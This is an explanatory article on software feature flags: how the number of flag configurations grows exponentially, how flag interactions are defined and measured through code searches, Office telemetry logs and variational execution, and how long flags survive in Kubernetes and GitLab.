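# Feature flag combinations and the interactions nobody has tested

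## Feature flags, configurations and interactions

A feature flag is a named setting that a program reads while it runs to determine whether some part of the program is active. Engineers also call it a toggle, a gate or a switch. Most flags have two values, on and off. A large product may contain hundreds or thousands of them, and because its developers can usually change one without changing the others, a single release can run with a vast number of flag combinations. The developers test only a few of these before release. Usually this causes no problems, but occasionally two flags that each work alone cause a fault together, and the users who have both switched on are the first to see it.

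In code, a flag is often no more than a condition:

```
if (isOn("new-checkout")) {
    showNewCheckout();
} else {
    showOldCheckout();
}
```

Both checkout pages ship to every customer. The function `isOn` looks up the stored value, which may be in a file or on a remote server, and the program takes one branch or the other. Whoever controls the stored value can therefore change what the program does without writing or shipping new code. Fowler (2010), in *Feature Flag*, describes run-time flags as the usual case but mentions teams that fix the value when they build the program, which keeps unfinished code out of the shipped file.

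### Why teams use flags

Hodgson's *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (2017) describes how an imaginary team uses one flag. The team makes a town-planning game and has to spend several weeks rewriting a core algorithm. Long-lived separate branches of the code have caused the programmers painful merges before, so they put the new version straight into the shared code, behind a flag that stays off. When the algorithm seems to work, they turn it on in the live game for themselves only, using a special cookie to recognise their own requests. Next they turn it on for a random 1% of players and check whether those players behave or spend differently from the other 99%. After that, they turn it on for everyone. Turning a flag on for a small share of users first, and enlarging the share if nothing goes wrong, is called a staged rollout.

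The team's product manager then asks to use the same flag system for an experiment. One group of players gets a changed crime-rate formula while a control group keeps the old one, and the team uses the data to settle an argument about which makes the better game. Hodgson sorts flags into four kinds, based on their purpose and how long they should stay in use.

| Kind of flag | What it is for | Expected life |
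|---|---|---|
| Release | Keeping unfinished work switched off in shipped code | A week or two, sometimes longer |
| Experiment | Giving groups of users different versions and comparing results | Hours to weeks |
| Ops | Letting operators shut off or cut back a feature in an emergency | Mostly short, though a few "kill switches" stay almost indefinitely |
| Permissioning | Giving some customers features that others lack | Often years |

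One online retailer that Hodgson advised had ops flags for many non-essential parts of its purchasing pages, so it could switch those parts off just before a product launch that would bring heavy traffic. Permissioning flags give paying customers different features from free customers who run the same software.

The expected lifespans in the table are advice, and actual lifespans are rather different. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) traced every flag added to and removed from two big open-source projects, Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, and GitLab, a platform for software developers. Developers of both projects design their flags for removal, but the median flag lasted 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 in GitLab. In August 2025, Kubernetes had 155 active flags and GitLab had 403, all of them plain on/off switches. Lifespan matters for combinations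 because a flag that survives two years is in the product alongside every flag added during that time, including flags added by people who have never heard of it.

### Flags that depend on each other

A configuration is one complete assignment of values to all the flags in a program. A short example from Schröder, Kevic and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Feature Flag Interdependencies in Microsoft Office*, has three flags:

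```
if (NEW_DESIGN && DARK_MODE) {
    reduceBrightness();
} else {
    showWhiteBackground();
    if (!RIPCORD_3456) {
        playAnimation();
    }
}
```

Three on/off flags make eight configurations. In two of them, NEW_DESIGN and DARK_MODE are both on, and the screen dims whether the third flag is on or off. The other six show a white background, three with an animation and three without, so the eight configurations produce only three behaviours. A user with DARK_MODE on and NEW_DESIGN off gets a white screen, which may be surprising.

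The `&&` sign means "and", and most programming languages evaluate it from left to right, stopping once the result is known. If NEW_DESIGN is off, the condition is false, and the program never reads DARK_MODE. The value of NEW_DESIGN therefore determines whether DARK_MODE has any effect. Schröder and colleagues call such flags interdependent.

Here both names are on one line, where any programmer can see the connection. It is much easier to miss when the checks are in different files. Suppose the code behind a NEW_DESIGN check calls a drawing routine in a second file, and another team later adds a DARK_MODE check inside that routine. DARK_MODE now works only for users who have the new design, though neither team intended this or wrote a line containing both flags. Schröder and colleagues found links of this kind between source files in Microsoft Office, which has about 12,000 active flags.

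A dependency is a connection in the code, and it may be harmless. An interaction is an effect of a combination of flag values that nobody can predict from the effect of each flag alone. The two only partly overlap, because a team may know about a dependency and plan for it, while two flags with no connection in the code can still interact if both fill up the same memory. *WIFI* (Böhm, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a talk on what the term should mean, starts from a textbook definition of interaction as "emergent behavior" that one cannot easily deduce from the individual features. The word "easily" leaves some room for argument, since an expert may foresee behavior that a newcomer would not.

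*Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* (Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from e-mail, in which one feature encrypts messages and another forwards them automatically. A sender encrypts a message to a colleague, whose mail system forwards it to a third person. If the colleague's system lacks that person's encryption key, it forwards the message in plain text. Each feature works on its own, but the combination exposes a secret message. Other interactions are useful. For example, encryption takes less work in a database that also compresses its data, because compressed data are smaller.

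An interaction can also require a flag to be off. Böhm and colleagues show a small program with two build-time options, Directed and Weighted. One of its faults appears only when both are off. A line included only when Directed is off uses a variable that only Weighted defines, so the program fails to compile. For release flags, Fowler considers it usually enough to test two configurations, one with every flag on and one with the flags that the team expects to have on in the next release. Turning every flag on will catch many faults that require two flags to be on together, but it cannot catch a fault that requires a flag to be off. The second configuration catches such a fault only if it happens to set the flags involved to the right values.

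### Measuring an interaction

For two flags, A and B, there is a simple formula. Let f be whatever the team measures, such as the percentage of sessions that crash. Then the interaction is

I = f(A and B) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither).

The formula for I subtracts a predicted value from the value observed with both flags on. The prediction assumes that the effects of the two flags add. Turning on A alone changes the measure by f(A only) − f(neither), and turning on B alone changes it by f(B only) − f(neither). Adding both changes to f(neither) gives the predicted value, f(A only) + f(B only) − f(neither).

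Suppose the failure rates are these:

| | B off | B on |
|---|---|---|
| **A off** | 1% | 1% |
| **A on** | 1% | 20% |

The prediction for both flags on is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1%. The observed rate is 20%, so I = 20 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 19 percentage points. A team that tests each flag only by itself finds no effect, because the failure rate rises only when both are on. Suppose another program has failure rates of 1% with neither flag on, 2% with only A, 3% with only B and 4% with both. Each flag raises the failure rate, but I is zero, so the team could predict the combined rate from separate tests.

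Adding effects is only one way to make the prediction; another is to multiply relative risks. Epidemiologists have argued over this choice for decades, and *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) shows that it can reverse the sign of the interaction. In data on lung cancer, the risk was 0.11% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95% for those exposed only to smoking, 0.67% for those exposed only to asbestos, and 4.5% for those exposed to both. The formula above gives a positive interaction of about 3 percentage points, but multiplying the relative risks gives a negative one. Smoking alone multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, so both together should have multiplied it by more than 50, but they multiplied it by about 41. VanderWeele and Knol add that whenever both factors have some effect, there must be an interaction on at least one of the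 two scales. Reporting "an interaction" without naming the scale therefore tells readers very little.

For flags, the difficulty is real but smaller than it looks. People who run online experiments often multiply effects instead of adding them. *Interaction effects in online experimentation* (Vermeer, 2023) gives the example of two experiments that raise sales conversion by 5% and 10%. Multiplying the effects predicts a combined increase of about 15.5%, compared with 15% from adding them. That half-point difference hardly matters if users who see both changes buy 50% less. In the failure-rate example, the two methods agree exactly because neither flag has any effect alone. The additive scale also has the practical advantage of giving the number of extra failures, which is 19 in every hundred sessions with both flags on.

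A staged rollout can miss even an interaction this large. Suppose the team turns on A for a random 1% of users and B for an independently chosen 1%. Only about one user in 10,000 has both. Among users with A on, the 99% without B fail at the ordinary rate of 1% and the 1% with B fail at 20%, for an average of 1.19%, against 1% for everyone else. On a modest number of sessions, that difference looks like noise. Once each flag has reached half of all users, a quarter of all users have the faulty combination, and the failure rate among users with A on is 10.5%.

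### The telephone problem

Engineers encountered feature interactions long before anyone spoke of feature flags. Computer-controlled telephone switches arrived in the 1960s and let phone companies sell customers optional extras on top of the basic call (Zave, 1999, *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*). The phrase "feature interaction" seems to date from 1983, when the American telecommunications research company Bellcore published a large set of feature descriptions (Areces, Bouma and de Rijke, 1999, *Feature Interaction as a Satisfiability Problem*).

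The standard example is a phone customer who has both call waiting and call forwarding on busy. Call waiting plays a tone to a person who is already on the phone, so that they can switch to a new caller. Call forwarding on busy sends the new caller to another number. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature interaction*, ask what should happen when a second call comes in. Whether the network forwards the call or plays the tone, one of the features fails. Each feature is correct by its own description, but the two descriptions require incompatible responses to the same event.

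A second case from Calder and colleagues involves two customers. Alice has a screening feature that stops calls from her phone to Carol's number. Bob forwards his calls to Carol when he is busy. If Alice rings Bob while he is busy, her call goes through to Carol. Such cases are hard to detect, partly because the two features belong to different people and may act in different parts of the network. Calder and colleagues note that developers usually built and tested features in isolation.

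Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight common telephone features, which make 28 pairs, and found specified interactions in 20 of the pairs, 37 interactions in all. That is a startling share, but it may not hold for software in general. Telephone features all modify one basic service, as Zave points out, whereas flags in an office suite are spread over many separate jobs. Telephone features also had very few signals to work with, so a brief press on the phone's hook could put a caller on hold under one feature and add a third person under another.

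Zave also objects to treating every interaction as a fault. If the phone company gives forwarding priority over voice mail on a busy line, voice mail will sometimes do nothing, contrary to its own description, and that is what the company wanted. But somebody still has to make that decision, and they can only make it for a combination they have thought about.

### Tool flags

The same kind of switch now appears in AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out by calling tools. A tool flag determines whether an agent may use a given tool, such as e-mail, a web browser or a command line. It most closely resembles the permissioning flag in Hodgson's table. An agent's capability set is the set of tools switched on for it at one time, so four tool flags allow sixteen capability sets, from no tools to all four. An agent can leak private files only if it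 can both read them and send data out. Turning on a file-reading tool and an e-mail tool together therefore makes a leak possible, even if each tool works as intended and no programmer wrote code to connect them.

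## How fast the number of configurations grows

Three on/off flags make eight configurations and four make sixteen, because each new flag doubles the count. To see why, write out every configuration of the existing flags and make a second copy of the list. Add "new flag off" to each line of the first copy and "new flag on" to each line of the second. The two copies together contain every configuration of the larger set exactly once. A program without flags has one configuration, so a program with n on/off flags has

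2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^n.

Ten flags give 1,024 configurations, 20 give about a million and 30 about a billion. Every ten flags add roughly three zeros.

A machine that tests one configuration per second needs about 18 hours to test every configuration of 16 flags, and more than six months for 24 flags. With a thousand such machines, a team could add only about ten more flags without increasing the testing time.

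Some flags take more than two values. If the first flag has v₁ possible values, the second v₂ and so on, the same copying argument gives v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ configurations. This is the product rule, and 2^n is the case in which every v is 2. *How Configurable is Linux?* (Kuiter, Sundermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 44% of the Linux kernel's build-time options have three values. A programmer can leave such an option out, build it in, or compile it as a module to load later. Ten of these options give 59,049 configurations, compared with 1,024 for ten on/off flags.

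Flags that set an amount can add many more configurations than on/off flags. peter.sh (2026), an online inventory of settings in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, includes a flag for requesting that servers pad the opening messages of an encrypted connection by up to 16k bytes. If every amount counts as a separate value, this one flag has about as many settings as 14 on/off flags have configurations. Most of the amounts should behave alike, so it would be sensible to test only a few, perhaps the smallest and the largest.

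### Three real inventories

Kubernetes had 155 active flags in August 2025, which allow up to 2^155 configurations, or about 5 × 10^46. GitLab had 403, which allow up to about 2 × 10^121. The Chromium inventory listed 4,824 feature flags on 14 October 2026, which allow up to about 10^1452. That figure excludes another 1,554 command-line switches.

If a billion people each ran Kubernetes in a different configuration, they would cover a fraction of about 2 × 10^-38 of the possibilities. Real users cover far less, since most of them leave most flags at the default. This is mildly reassuring, because a fault does no harm in a configuration nobody runs. There are too many configurations to test them all, but their number is a poor guide to the number of faults because most flags do not interact.

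All three figures are upper limits. Kubernetes developers can lock a flag to its default value so that people running the software cannot change it, and each locked flag halves the count. The Chromium inventory lists some names twice, and many of its flags matter only on Android or only on ChromeOS. If only half of the 4,824 flags apply to any one copy of the browser, the count falls to its square root, about 10^726, which is still far too many to test.

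### When one flag requires another

Rules between flags also reduce the count. If B requires A, B cannot be on while A is off, so three of the four combinations remain. The counts for groups of flags with no rule connecting them still multiply. *Exploiting d-DNNFs for Repetitive Counting Queries on Feature Models* (Sundermann, Raab and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which at least one of A and B must be on, while C is free. A and B together have three valid settings and C has two, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 valid configurations instead of 8.

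If Kubernetes developers grouped 154 of their 155 flags into 77 pairs and made one flag in each pair require the other, there would be 3^77 × 2, or about 10^37, valid configurations. Only one in four billion of the original configurations would remain, but the number would still grow exponentially, with each additional pair of flags multiplying it by 3 instead of 4.

Only much tighter rules stop the growth from being exponential. If each flag requires the one before it, the flags can only be turned on in order, and n flags have just n + 1 valid configurations. The same is true if at most one flag may be on at a time. With either rule, 155 flags would have 156 configurations, and a team could test them all in a morning. Teams that add flags independently are unlikely to produce such a chain.

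A single rule can still remove more configurations than its author expects. In *Evaluating state-of-the-art #SAT solvers on industrial configuration spaces*, Sundermann, Heß and colleagues (2023) describe a simplified range of cars with 42 valid configurations, 21 of them automatic. A developer adds the rule that automatic cars need digital maps of the USA. Those maps require navigation, a radio and a USB port, so only 4 automatic configurations remain and the total drops to 25.

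Many rules between flags do not forbid any configurations. One Chromium flag, which lets each audio stream on Android choose its own device, requires two other flags and "otherwise it will have no effect". A user can still turn it on alone, so all eight configurations of the three flags remain possible. As in the dark-mode example, there are fewer behaviours than configurations, in this case at most five. The limit of five assumes the developer is right that the flag does nothing without the other two, and checking that would require a test.

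The effect of rules varies widely among real products. Among the 62 industrial models that Sundermann, Raab and colleagues examined, one from financial services has 771 features. Without rules, those features would allow about 10^232 configurations, but only about 10^13 are valid, roughly as many as 43 unrestricted flags would give. Testing them at one per second would still take about 300,000 years. By contrast, a model of a car maker's products has about 10^1534 valid configurations.

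In the Linux kernel, rules about which options can be combined did not stop the number of valid configurations from growing exponentially. Kuiter and colleagues found that only about one configuration in 10^130 obeys these rules. The number of options grew roughly linearly, from 2,907 in 2002 to 19,338 in early 2024. The number of valid configurations grew from about 10^632 in 2002 to 10^922 in a release from 2007. *Linux Kernel Configurations at Scale* (2025) describes a collection of more than 200,000 randomly generated kernel configurations, equal to about one part in 10^917 of the number of valid configurations in 2007.

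These Linux totals are rough. When Kuiter and colleagues used a second program to extract the rules from the same 2002 source code, they got 10^424. For kernels after 2007, they could not count the configurations exactly. If rules only link a feature to its parent in a tree, a program can count each branch separately and combine the results. This method no longer works when a rule links two distant branches. Sundermann, Heß and colleagues tried 21 counting programs on 15 systems, with a limit of ten minutes per model, and none of the programs could count two of the systems.

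### Configurations, pairs and pairs of values

People often confuse the number of configurations with two much smaller numbers. The first is the number of pairs of flags. Each of n flags can pair with n − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The second is the number of pairs of flag values. Each pair of on/off flags has four joint settings, so there are 4 × n(n − 1)/2 = 2n(n − 1) pairs of values.

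| | Flags | Pairs of flags | Pairs of flag values | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | 155 | 11,935 | 47,740 | 5 × 10^46 |
| GitLab | 403 | 81,003 | 324,012 | 2 × 10^121 |
| Chromium | 4,824 | 11,633,076 | 46,532,304 | 10^1452 |
| Microsoft Office | 12,000 | 71,994,000 | 287,976,000 | 10^3612 |

The Office row corrects a published figure. If Office's 12,000 flags were all on/off switches, they would have 2^12,000 configurations, or about 10^3612. Schröder and colleagues write that testing all possible combinations would, under the same assumption, mean about 7.2 × 10^7 "testable combinations", but that is the number of pairs of flags (12,000 × 11,999 / 2). Some Office flags have more than two values, so the true number of configurations is higher still.

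The slip does not damage their argument that nobody can test everything. If anything, it understates the problem. A thousand machines, each running one test per second, could finish 72 million tests in 20 hours, so the published number makes exhaustive testing look affordable for Microsoft, when no budget could cover 10^3612 tests.

A t-way combination is a choice of values for t flags, such as A on, B off and C on for t = 3. The number of t-way combinations is the number of ways to choose t flags from n, multiplied by 2^t. Kubernetes has 608,685 groups of three flags and therefore 4,869,480 three-way combinations. For a fixed t, this number grows roughly as n^t, so doubling the number of flags multiplies the pairs by about 4 and the triples by about 8, while it squares the number of configurations.

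A single test also covers many pairs of values. Every Kubernetes configuration sets all 155 flags and therefore contains 11,935 pairs, so a short list of well-chosen tests can cover all 47,740 possible pairs.

### How flags accumulate

The number of flags, n, changes over time, which makes it harder for a team to plan around. Tërnava measured this change in Kubernetes and GitLab using their version histories, which record every edit to the code. A script searched the files that define the flags and logged the date whenever a definition appeared or disappeared. Tërnava then checked the results by hand against the edit logs for ten randomly chosen flags from each project.

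| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period with flags | January 2017 to August 2025 | July 2020 to August 2025 |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Net growth per year | 13.3 | 78.6 |
| Median lifespan | 734 days | 185 days |
| Longest life of any removed flag | 2,305 days | 1,696 days |
| Active flags older than that | 8 | 25 |

In a project with ten million lines of code, a net gain of 13.3 flags a year multiplies the number of configurations by 2^13.3, or about 10,000, every year. The number of pairs grows much more slowly. Going from 155 flags to 168 would increase it by about 18%.

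The Kubernetes growth rate is measured from March 2019, when the project already had 70 flags. GitLab's average of 78.6 flags a year covers its whole flag history, including 2020, when the count went from 1 to 335 and a single migration added 222 flags. From then until August 2025 the count rose only to 403, which is about 15 flags a year and close to the Kubernetes rate. A forecast of GitLab's next five years based on the 78.6 average would therefore probably be far off.

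The Kubernetes totals for flags added and removed also look inflated. In April 2022 the developers alphabetized their flag definitions, and the script logged 112 additions and 123 removals in one day. Two similar cleanups affected another 99 flags. If all of these entries are in the totals, about 390 real additions and 240 real removals remain, and the share of flags removed drops from 74% to about 60%. Net growth is unaffected, since the script counts a moved line as one addition and one removal.

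The median lifespans come from a method that medical researchers use to study patient survival. Averaging only the removed flags would give 472 days for Kubernetes and 166 for GitLab, but that leaves out the remaining flags, including the oldest. The survival method counts a flag that is still active after 1,000 days as having lasted at least that long. The median is about six release cycles for both projects. GitLab releases monthly and Kubernetes only a few times a year, which seems to explain most of the difference in days.

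Tërnava calls the flags in the last row of the table de facto permanent. One of them, HPAScaleToZero, controls whether Kubernetes may shrink a service to zero running copies when it has no work. It had been in alpha, the earliest stage, since 2019. Calling it permanent may be premature, as it had lasted only 48 days longer than the previous record and someone may still remove it. Old flags continue to multiply the number of possible configurations while they remain. GitLab's 25 old flags multiply it by 2^25, or about 34 million.

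### Removing flags

Taking out a flag reverses the doubling. The team decides which value to keep, then deletes the condition and the code for the other value. If every customer now uses the new checkout page from the earlier example, all that remains is this:

```
showNewCheckout();
```

Removing a flag from the code halves the number of configurations, provided that no rule tied the flag to others. Turning a flag on for every user does not, because the old branch is still in the program. Anyone with access to the setting can turn that branch back on, perhaps years later and alongside flags that did not exist when it last ran.

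Most developers eventually remove their flags. Hoyos, Abdalkareem and colleagues (2021) studied 12 Python projects in *On the Removal of Feature Toggles* and found that developers removed 75% of the pieces of flag-related code within 49 weeks. They also surveyed 61 practitioners, most of whom said they remove a flag once its feature is stable, during a regular audit, or while reorganising code. Only about 5% said they keep emergency switches for long periods or never remove flags. These respondents may be more diligent than average about removing flags, since 24 of them maintain flag software.

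New flags arrive faster than developers remove old ones. Hoyos and colleagues describe an earlier study of 35 Chrome releases in which the number of flags rose steadily, dipped once when the developers ran a clean-up campaign, and then started rising again. Half of the flags lasted for more than 12 releases.

One way to make removal routine is to give each flag an expiry date. Kubernetes developers write theirs in a comment beside the flag's definition, so a flag that became standard in version 1.33 may be marked for removal in 1.36. The comment doesn't force anyone to remove the flag, and Kubernetes has kept gaining flags. That growth is weak evidence against expiry dates, because nobody has measured how many flags Kubernetes would have without them.

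A stricter policy, one-in-one-out, requires developers to remove an old flag before adding a new one. It would hold n steady but not shrink the existing configuration space. Tërnava recommends it for projects that gain five or more flags a month and puts GitLab in that group, at 6.5 a month. That figure again includes the rush of 2020. Since then GitLab has gained between one and two flags a month, which would count as sustainable under Tërnava's thresholds.

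Uber built a tool called Piranha that removes the code for stale flags, and other engineers later extended it to work across programming languages. Meta has automated the removal of dead code more generally. Tërnava mentions these tools but gives no figures for how much they slow the growth of flags. These tools do the tedious editing, but someone still has to decide whether a flag is finished and which value to keep.

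Removing flags will not by itself make exhaustive testing possible. If Kubernetes developers cut their flags from 155 to 77, they would still have about 10^23 configurations. To test every configuration in a day, at one per second, they could keep only 16 flags. Halving the flags helps much more with testing pairs, because it removes three-quarters of them, leaving 2,926.

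## How often flags interact, and how this is measured

Testing 2,926 pairs is wasteful if only a few of them interact, and insufficient if flags often interact in larger groups. Researchers have studied how often flags interact by reading source code, searching the logs of programs in use, and running many configurations at once. Bug reports and live experiments on users provide further evidence, though bug reports mostly cover configurations that people already use. A percentage can be calculated from only two studies, in which roughly 5% and 7% of flags interacted. These figures may not apply to software in general, because each method detects only certain kinds of interaction.

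### Reading the code

The plainest sign of an interaction is a condition that mentions two flags. Tërnava and colleagues (2022), in *On the Interaction of Feature Toggles*, searched five open-source projects and found that 7% of the flags interacted with each other, while 33% interacted with some other expression in the code. The developers had joined them with "and" or "or", or had put one `if` statement inside another. These two lines show the difference:

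```
if (isOn("new-checkout") && isOn("gift-cards")) { ... }
if (isOn("new-checkout") && cartTotal > 100) { ... }
```

The top line combines two flags. The bottom line combines a flag with the value of the customer's cart, so a tester needs to try both flag values with a cheap cart and an expensive one. If a third of flags are combined with data like this, running every flag configuration once would still leave much of their behaviour untested.

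If 7% of flags interacted, Kubernetes would have about 11 interacting flags, with 2,048 possible configurations, and GitLab would have about 28, with 268 million. Testing every configuration at one per second would take 34 minutes for Kubernetes and eight and a half years for GitLab. The GitLab figure assumes the worst case, in which all 28 flags interact as one group.

Tërnava and colleagues also found that the number of interactions increased over time, by 22% on average. This may only reflect the growth in flags. If the share of interacting pairs stayed constant, a project with 10% more flags would have about 21% more interactions.

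Connected flags can be far apart in the code. In *Feature Toggle Usage Patterns*, Rahman (2023) counted about 3,100 flags in 38 components of Chromium and interviewed 15 Google developers. In the median case, nested flags, which sit inside other flags' conditions, were shared by five files, and "spread" flags spanned two components. These early results suggest that a developer who reads one file will often miss some of the connections between flags, but they do not give the share of flags that are nested.

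*TS-Detector* (Rahman, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches for such patterns and tests it on ten open-source projects in six programming languages. The tool's true positive rates were 86.4% for nested flags, 80% for spread flags and 66.6% for dead ones, which at face value means it misses about one nested flag in seven and one dead flag in three. For two other patterns, the paper reports a true negative rate of 100%, meaning no false alarms, but a tool that never reported anything would also score 100%.

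Some connections between features in the code have no practical effect. Kolesnikov, Apel and colleagues, in *On the Relation of External and Internal Feature Interactions*, give the example of an audio-streaming server that can handle 100 listeners with all its optional features off. Encryption reduces this by 15 listeners, and adding metadata to the stream reduces it by 5, so the server should handle 80 with both features on. It handles 75, because it also has to encrypt the metadata. By the formula for I, the interaction is 75 − 85 − 95 + 100 = −5 listeners. A search of the code would find this interaction, and it would also find one between encryption and a feature that logs each listener's network address, because the logging feature calls the encryption code. But an address is so short that encrypting it makes no measurable difference.

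Kolesnikov and colleagues compared feature interactions in the code with interactions in measured performance for an encryption library, mbedTLS, and a database, SQLite. Features that interacted in the code also interacted in performance, but the researchers' attempts to predict performance interactions automatically from the code were mostly unsuccessful.

Code searches also miss interactions between flags with no connection in the code, such as two that fill up the same memory.

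### Reading the logs

Every time Microsoft Office reads a flag, it logs the time and the flag's value. Schröder and colleagues used these logs to find pairs of flags in which the value of one decides whether the program reads the other. This method works whatever language the programmers used, because the logs look the same. One such dependency was in a configuration file that lays out menus in Word, and a search limited to program code would have missed it.

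If A decides whether the program reads B, then B should appear in the log soon after A has one value and should be missing after A has the other. A small example from Schröder and colleagues has three sessions:

| Session | Flags read, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | A off, C off |
| 2 | B off, C off |
| 3 | A on, B off, C off |

The method moves a time window, one second long in this example, along each log and records every pair of readings inside it. These pairs form a co-occurrence graph. Each point is a flag with a particular value, such as "A on", and an arrow leads from it to any reading that came later in the same window. Here the arrows lead from "A off" to C, from "B off" to C, and from "A on" to both B and C.

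Most of these arrows are coincidences that simple reasoning can remove. The program read C after finding A on and also after finding A off, so A does not determine whether it reads C. B was off every time, so the log can't show what would happen with B on, and the arrow from B to C must also be removed. Only the arrow from A to B remains. The program read B after finding A on but not after finding A off, so A appears to determine whether it reads B.

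Real logs are too messy for this kind of elimination. Lines go missing or arrive in the wrong order, different Office programs use the same flag differently, and developers change the code while the logs accumulate. A single stray line could rule out a genuine dependency. Schröder and colleagues therefore replaced yes-or-no reasoning with proportions.

In an ideal dependency, the program reads B if and only if A is on. Then P(B given A on), the proportion of "A on" readings that B follows, is 1, and P(B given A off) is 0. Looking backwards from B, P(A on given B) is 1 and P(A off given B) is 0. The error score is the average distance of the four observed proportions from these ideal values:

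E_on = [(1 − P(B given A on)) + P(B given A off) + (1 − P(A on given B)) + P(A off given B)] / 4.

Swapping "on" and "off" gives E_off, the score for the possibility that the program reads B only when A is off. A score of 0 is a perfect match, but real dependencies rarely reach it because the program may also read B elsewhere, or read A without reaching B.

Schröder and colleagues work through a pair of real flags. The program read B 5,152 times in all.

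| | A on | A off |
|---|---|---|
| Times the program read A with this value | 10,089 | 5,152 |
| Times B followed within the window | 10 | 4,644 |
| Share of these A readings that B followed | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Share of all B readings that came after this value | 0.00 | 0.90 |

For "A off leads to B", the score is (0.00 + 0.10 + 0.00 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.05. For "A on leads to B", it is (1.00 + 0.90 + 1.00 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.95. The reverse idea, that B decides whether the program reads A, scores 0.50 for both values of B. So the program most likely reads B when A is off. The ten readings of B after A on would have ruled out this dependency under the simple method, but they barely affect the score here.

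Schröder and colleagues ran the method for a week on logs from one platform and one branch of the Office code. They collected about 2.5 million flag readings a day from 80,000 sessions. The logs contained 12,791 flags, which can form almost 82 million pairs. Of these, 5,946,317 occurred together within a one-microsecond window, and 593 pairs, involving 612 flags, had an error score of 0.25 or less.

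To see how many of the dependencies were real, they looked up 200 pairs in the source code. If the examiner could not establish a connection, typically after about 15 minutes, the pair counted as a false alarm. This table covers the checked pairs with at least 100 readings of B and of each value of A:

| Highest error score allowed | Pairs found | Pairs checked | Real dependencies | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
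| 0.05 | 98 | 28 | 28 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 593 | 62 | 56 | 90% |
| 0.50 | 326,418 | 89 | 59 | 66% |

The 90% figure is approximate because it comes from only 62 pairs. Even a random sample of that size would leave a range of roughly 80% to 95%, and the researchers chose these pairs to cover a spread of scores, not at random.

Recall, the share of all real dependencies that the method finds, is unknown because nobody has a complete list to compare with. It may be low, since only 56 of the 107 real dependencies among the 200 checked pairs met the standard for the final list of 593. Most of the rest had too few readings.

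The total also depends on where the researchers set the limit. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.50 added 27 checked pairs, of which 3 were real dependencies. Twenty-seven hand-picked pairs cannot support a reliable estimate, but if that 11% held for all the pairs between the two limits, Office would have about 36,000 more dependencies, sixty times the 593 on the list. That is a good reason not to treat 593 as a count of the dependencies in Office.

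With that caution, 612 of 12,791 flags is just under 5%, close to the 7% from the code searches. Schröder and colleagues dispute Hodgson's remark that most flags will not interact, writing that the reality in Office is "quite the opposite", with hundreds of interdependent flags. Their numbers fit both statements, since 5% of so many flags is still hundreds.

The method finds only cases where one flag's value determines whether the program reads another flag. It would miss the mail features that leaked an encrypted message, because the program can read both flags every time and still leak the message. It also misses a dependency if one value of the first flag never occurs in the logs, as when that flag is on for everybody. A one-microsecond window excludes pairs of flags that the program reads on either side of a slow operation, such as copying and pasting. Schröder and colleagues expect longer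 windows to find more of these pairs.

### Running many configurations at once

Running every configuration would reveal any interaction that the test inputs can trigger. This is possible for a small program, but it takes a lot of computing time. Nuttinck and Halin describe a test of all 26,000 or so configurations of JHipster, a code generator for web applications. The test took 4,376 machine-hours on a cluster of 80 machines.

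Most of that work is repetition, because two configurations that differ in one option usually execute nearly the same instructions. Variational execution avoids the repetition by running the program once for all configurations and splitting the work only where they differ. Wong, Meinicke and colleagues, in *Faster Variational Execution with Transparent Bytecode Transformation*, illustrate it with a small blogging program, which looks like this in shortened form:

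```
text = getContent();
if (SMILEY)  text = text.replace(":]", "<img...>");
if (WEATHER) text = text.replace("[:w:]", getWeather());
```

The program has three flags. SMILEY turns the characters `:]` into a picture of a smile, WEATHER replaces the tag `[:w:]` with the current temperature, and FAHRENHEIT, which `getWeather` reads, selects the unit. Suppose the blog post is "It's [:w:]".

At the start, all eight configurations have the same text, so the program stores it once. At the SMILEY line, the text splits into two versions. The last two characters of the weather tag happen to be `:]`, so with SMILEY on they become a picture and the tag is ruined. At the WEATHER line, the program fetches the temperature once for all configurations that need it, then converts it only for those that use Fahrenheit. The eight configurations end with four texts:

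| Flags | Configurations | Text |
|---|---|---|
| SMILEY on | 4 | `It's [:w<img...>` |
| SMILEY off, WEATHER on, FAHRENHEIT on | 1 | `It's 86°F` |
| SMILEY off, WEATHER on, FAHRENHEIT off | 1 | `It's 30°C` |
| SMILEY off, WEATHER off | 2 | `It's [:w:]` |

Each text has a formula that records which configurations it belongs to. The researchers can therefore see the fault, which is that turning on WEATHER has no effect when SMILEY is on. They can also see which flags cause it, whereas an ordinary failed test would give them only one bad page and a list of settings.

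The example is modelled on WordPress, a blogging system whose plugins are written by many different developers. Nguyen, Kästner and Nguyen (2014), in *Exploring variability-aware execution for testing plugin-based web applications*, applied the method to 50 WordPress plugins, each of which could be on or off. That makes 2^50 combinations, or about a quadrillion, and testing them separately at one per second would take about 36 million years. Their program covered them all in seven minutes and found a previously unknown plugin conflict.

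Finishing in seven minutes would be impossible if all 50 plugins affected one another in complicated ways. In *On Essential Configuration Complexity*, Meinicke, Wong and colleagues (2016) measured how much a program's configurations differ. They define essential configuration complexity as the differences that remain to be explored once the computer shares everything it can across configurations. They ran eight Java programs in all their configurations and counted the instructions, including any that had to run several times on different values. The last column below shows that count divided by the average for a single configuration.

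| Program | Options | Valid configurations | Work compared with one configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetty, a web server | 7 | 128 | 1.0 times |
| Mine Pump, a small academic program | 6 | 64 | 1.1 times |
| GPL, a graph library | 15 | 146 | 1.9 times |
| Prevayler, a database | 8 | 256 | 1.9 times |
| Checkstyle, a code checker | 141 | more than 2^135 | 2.1 times |
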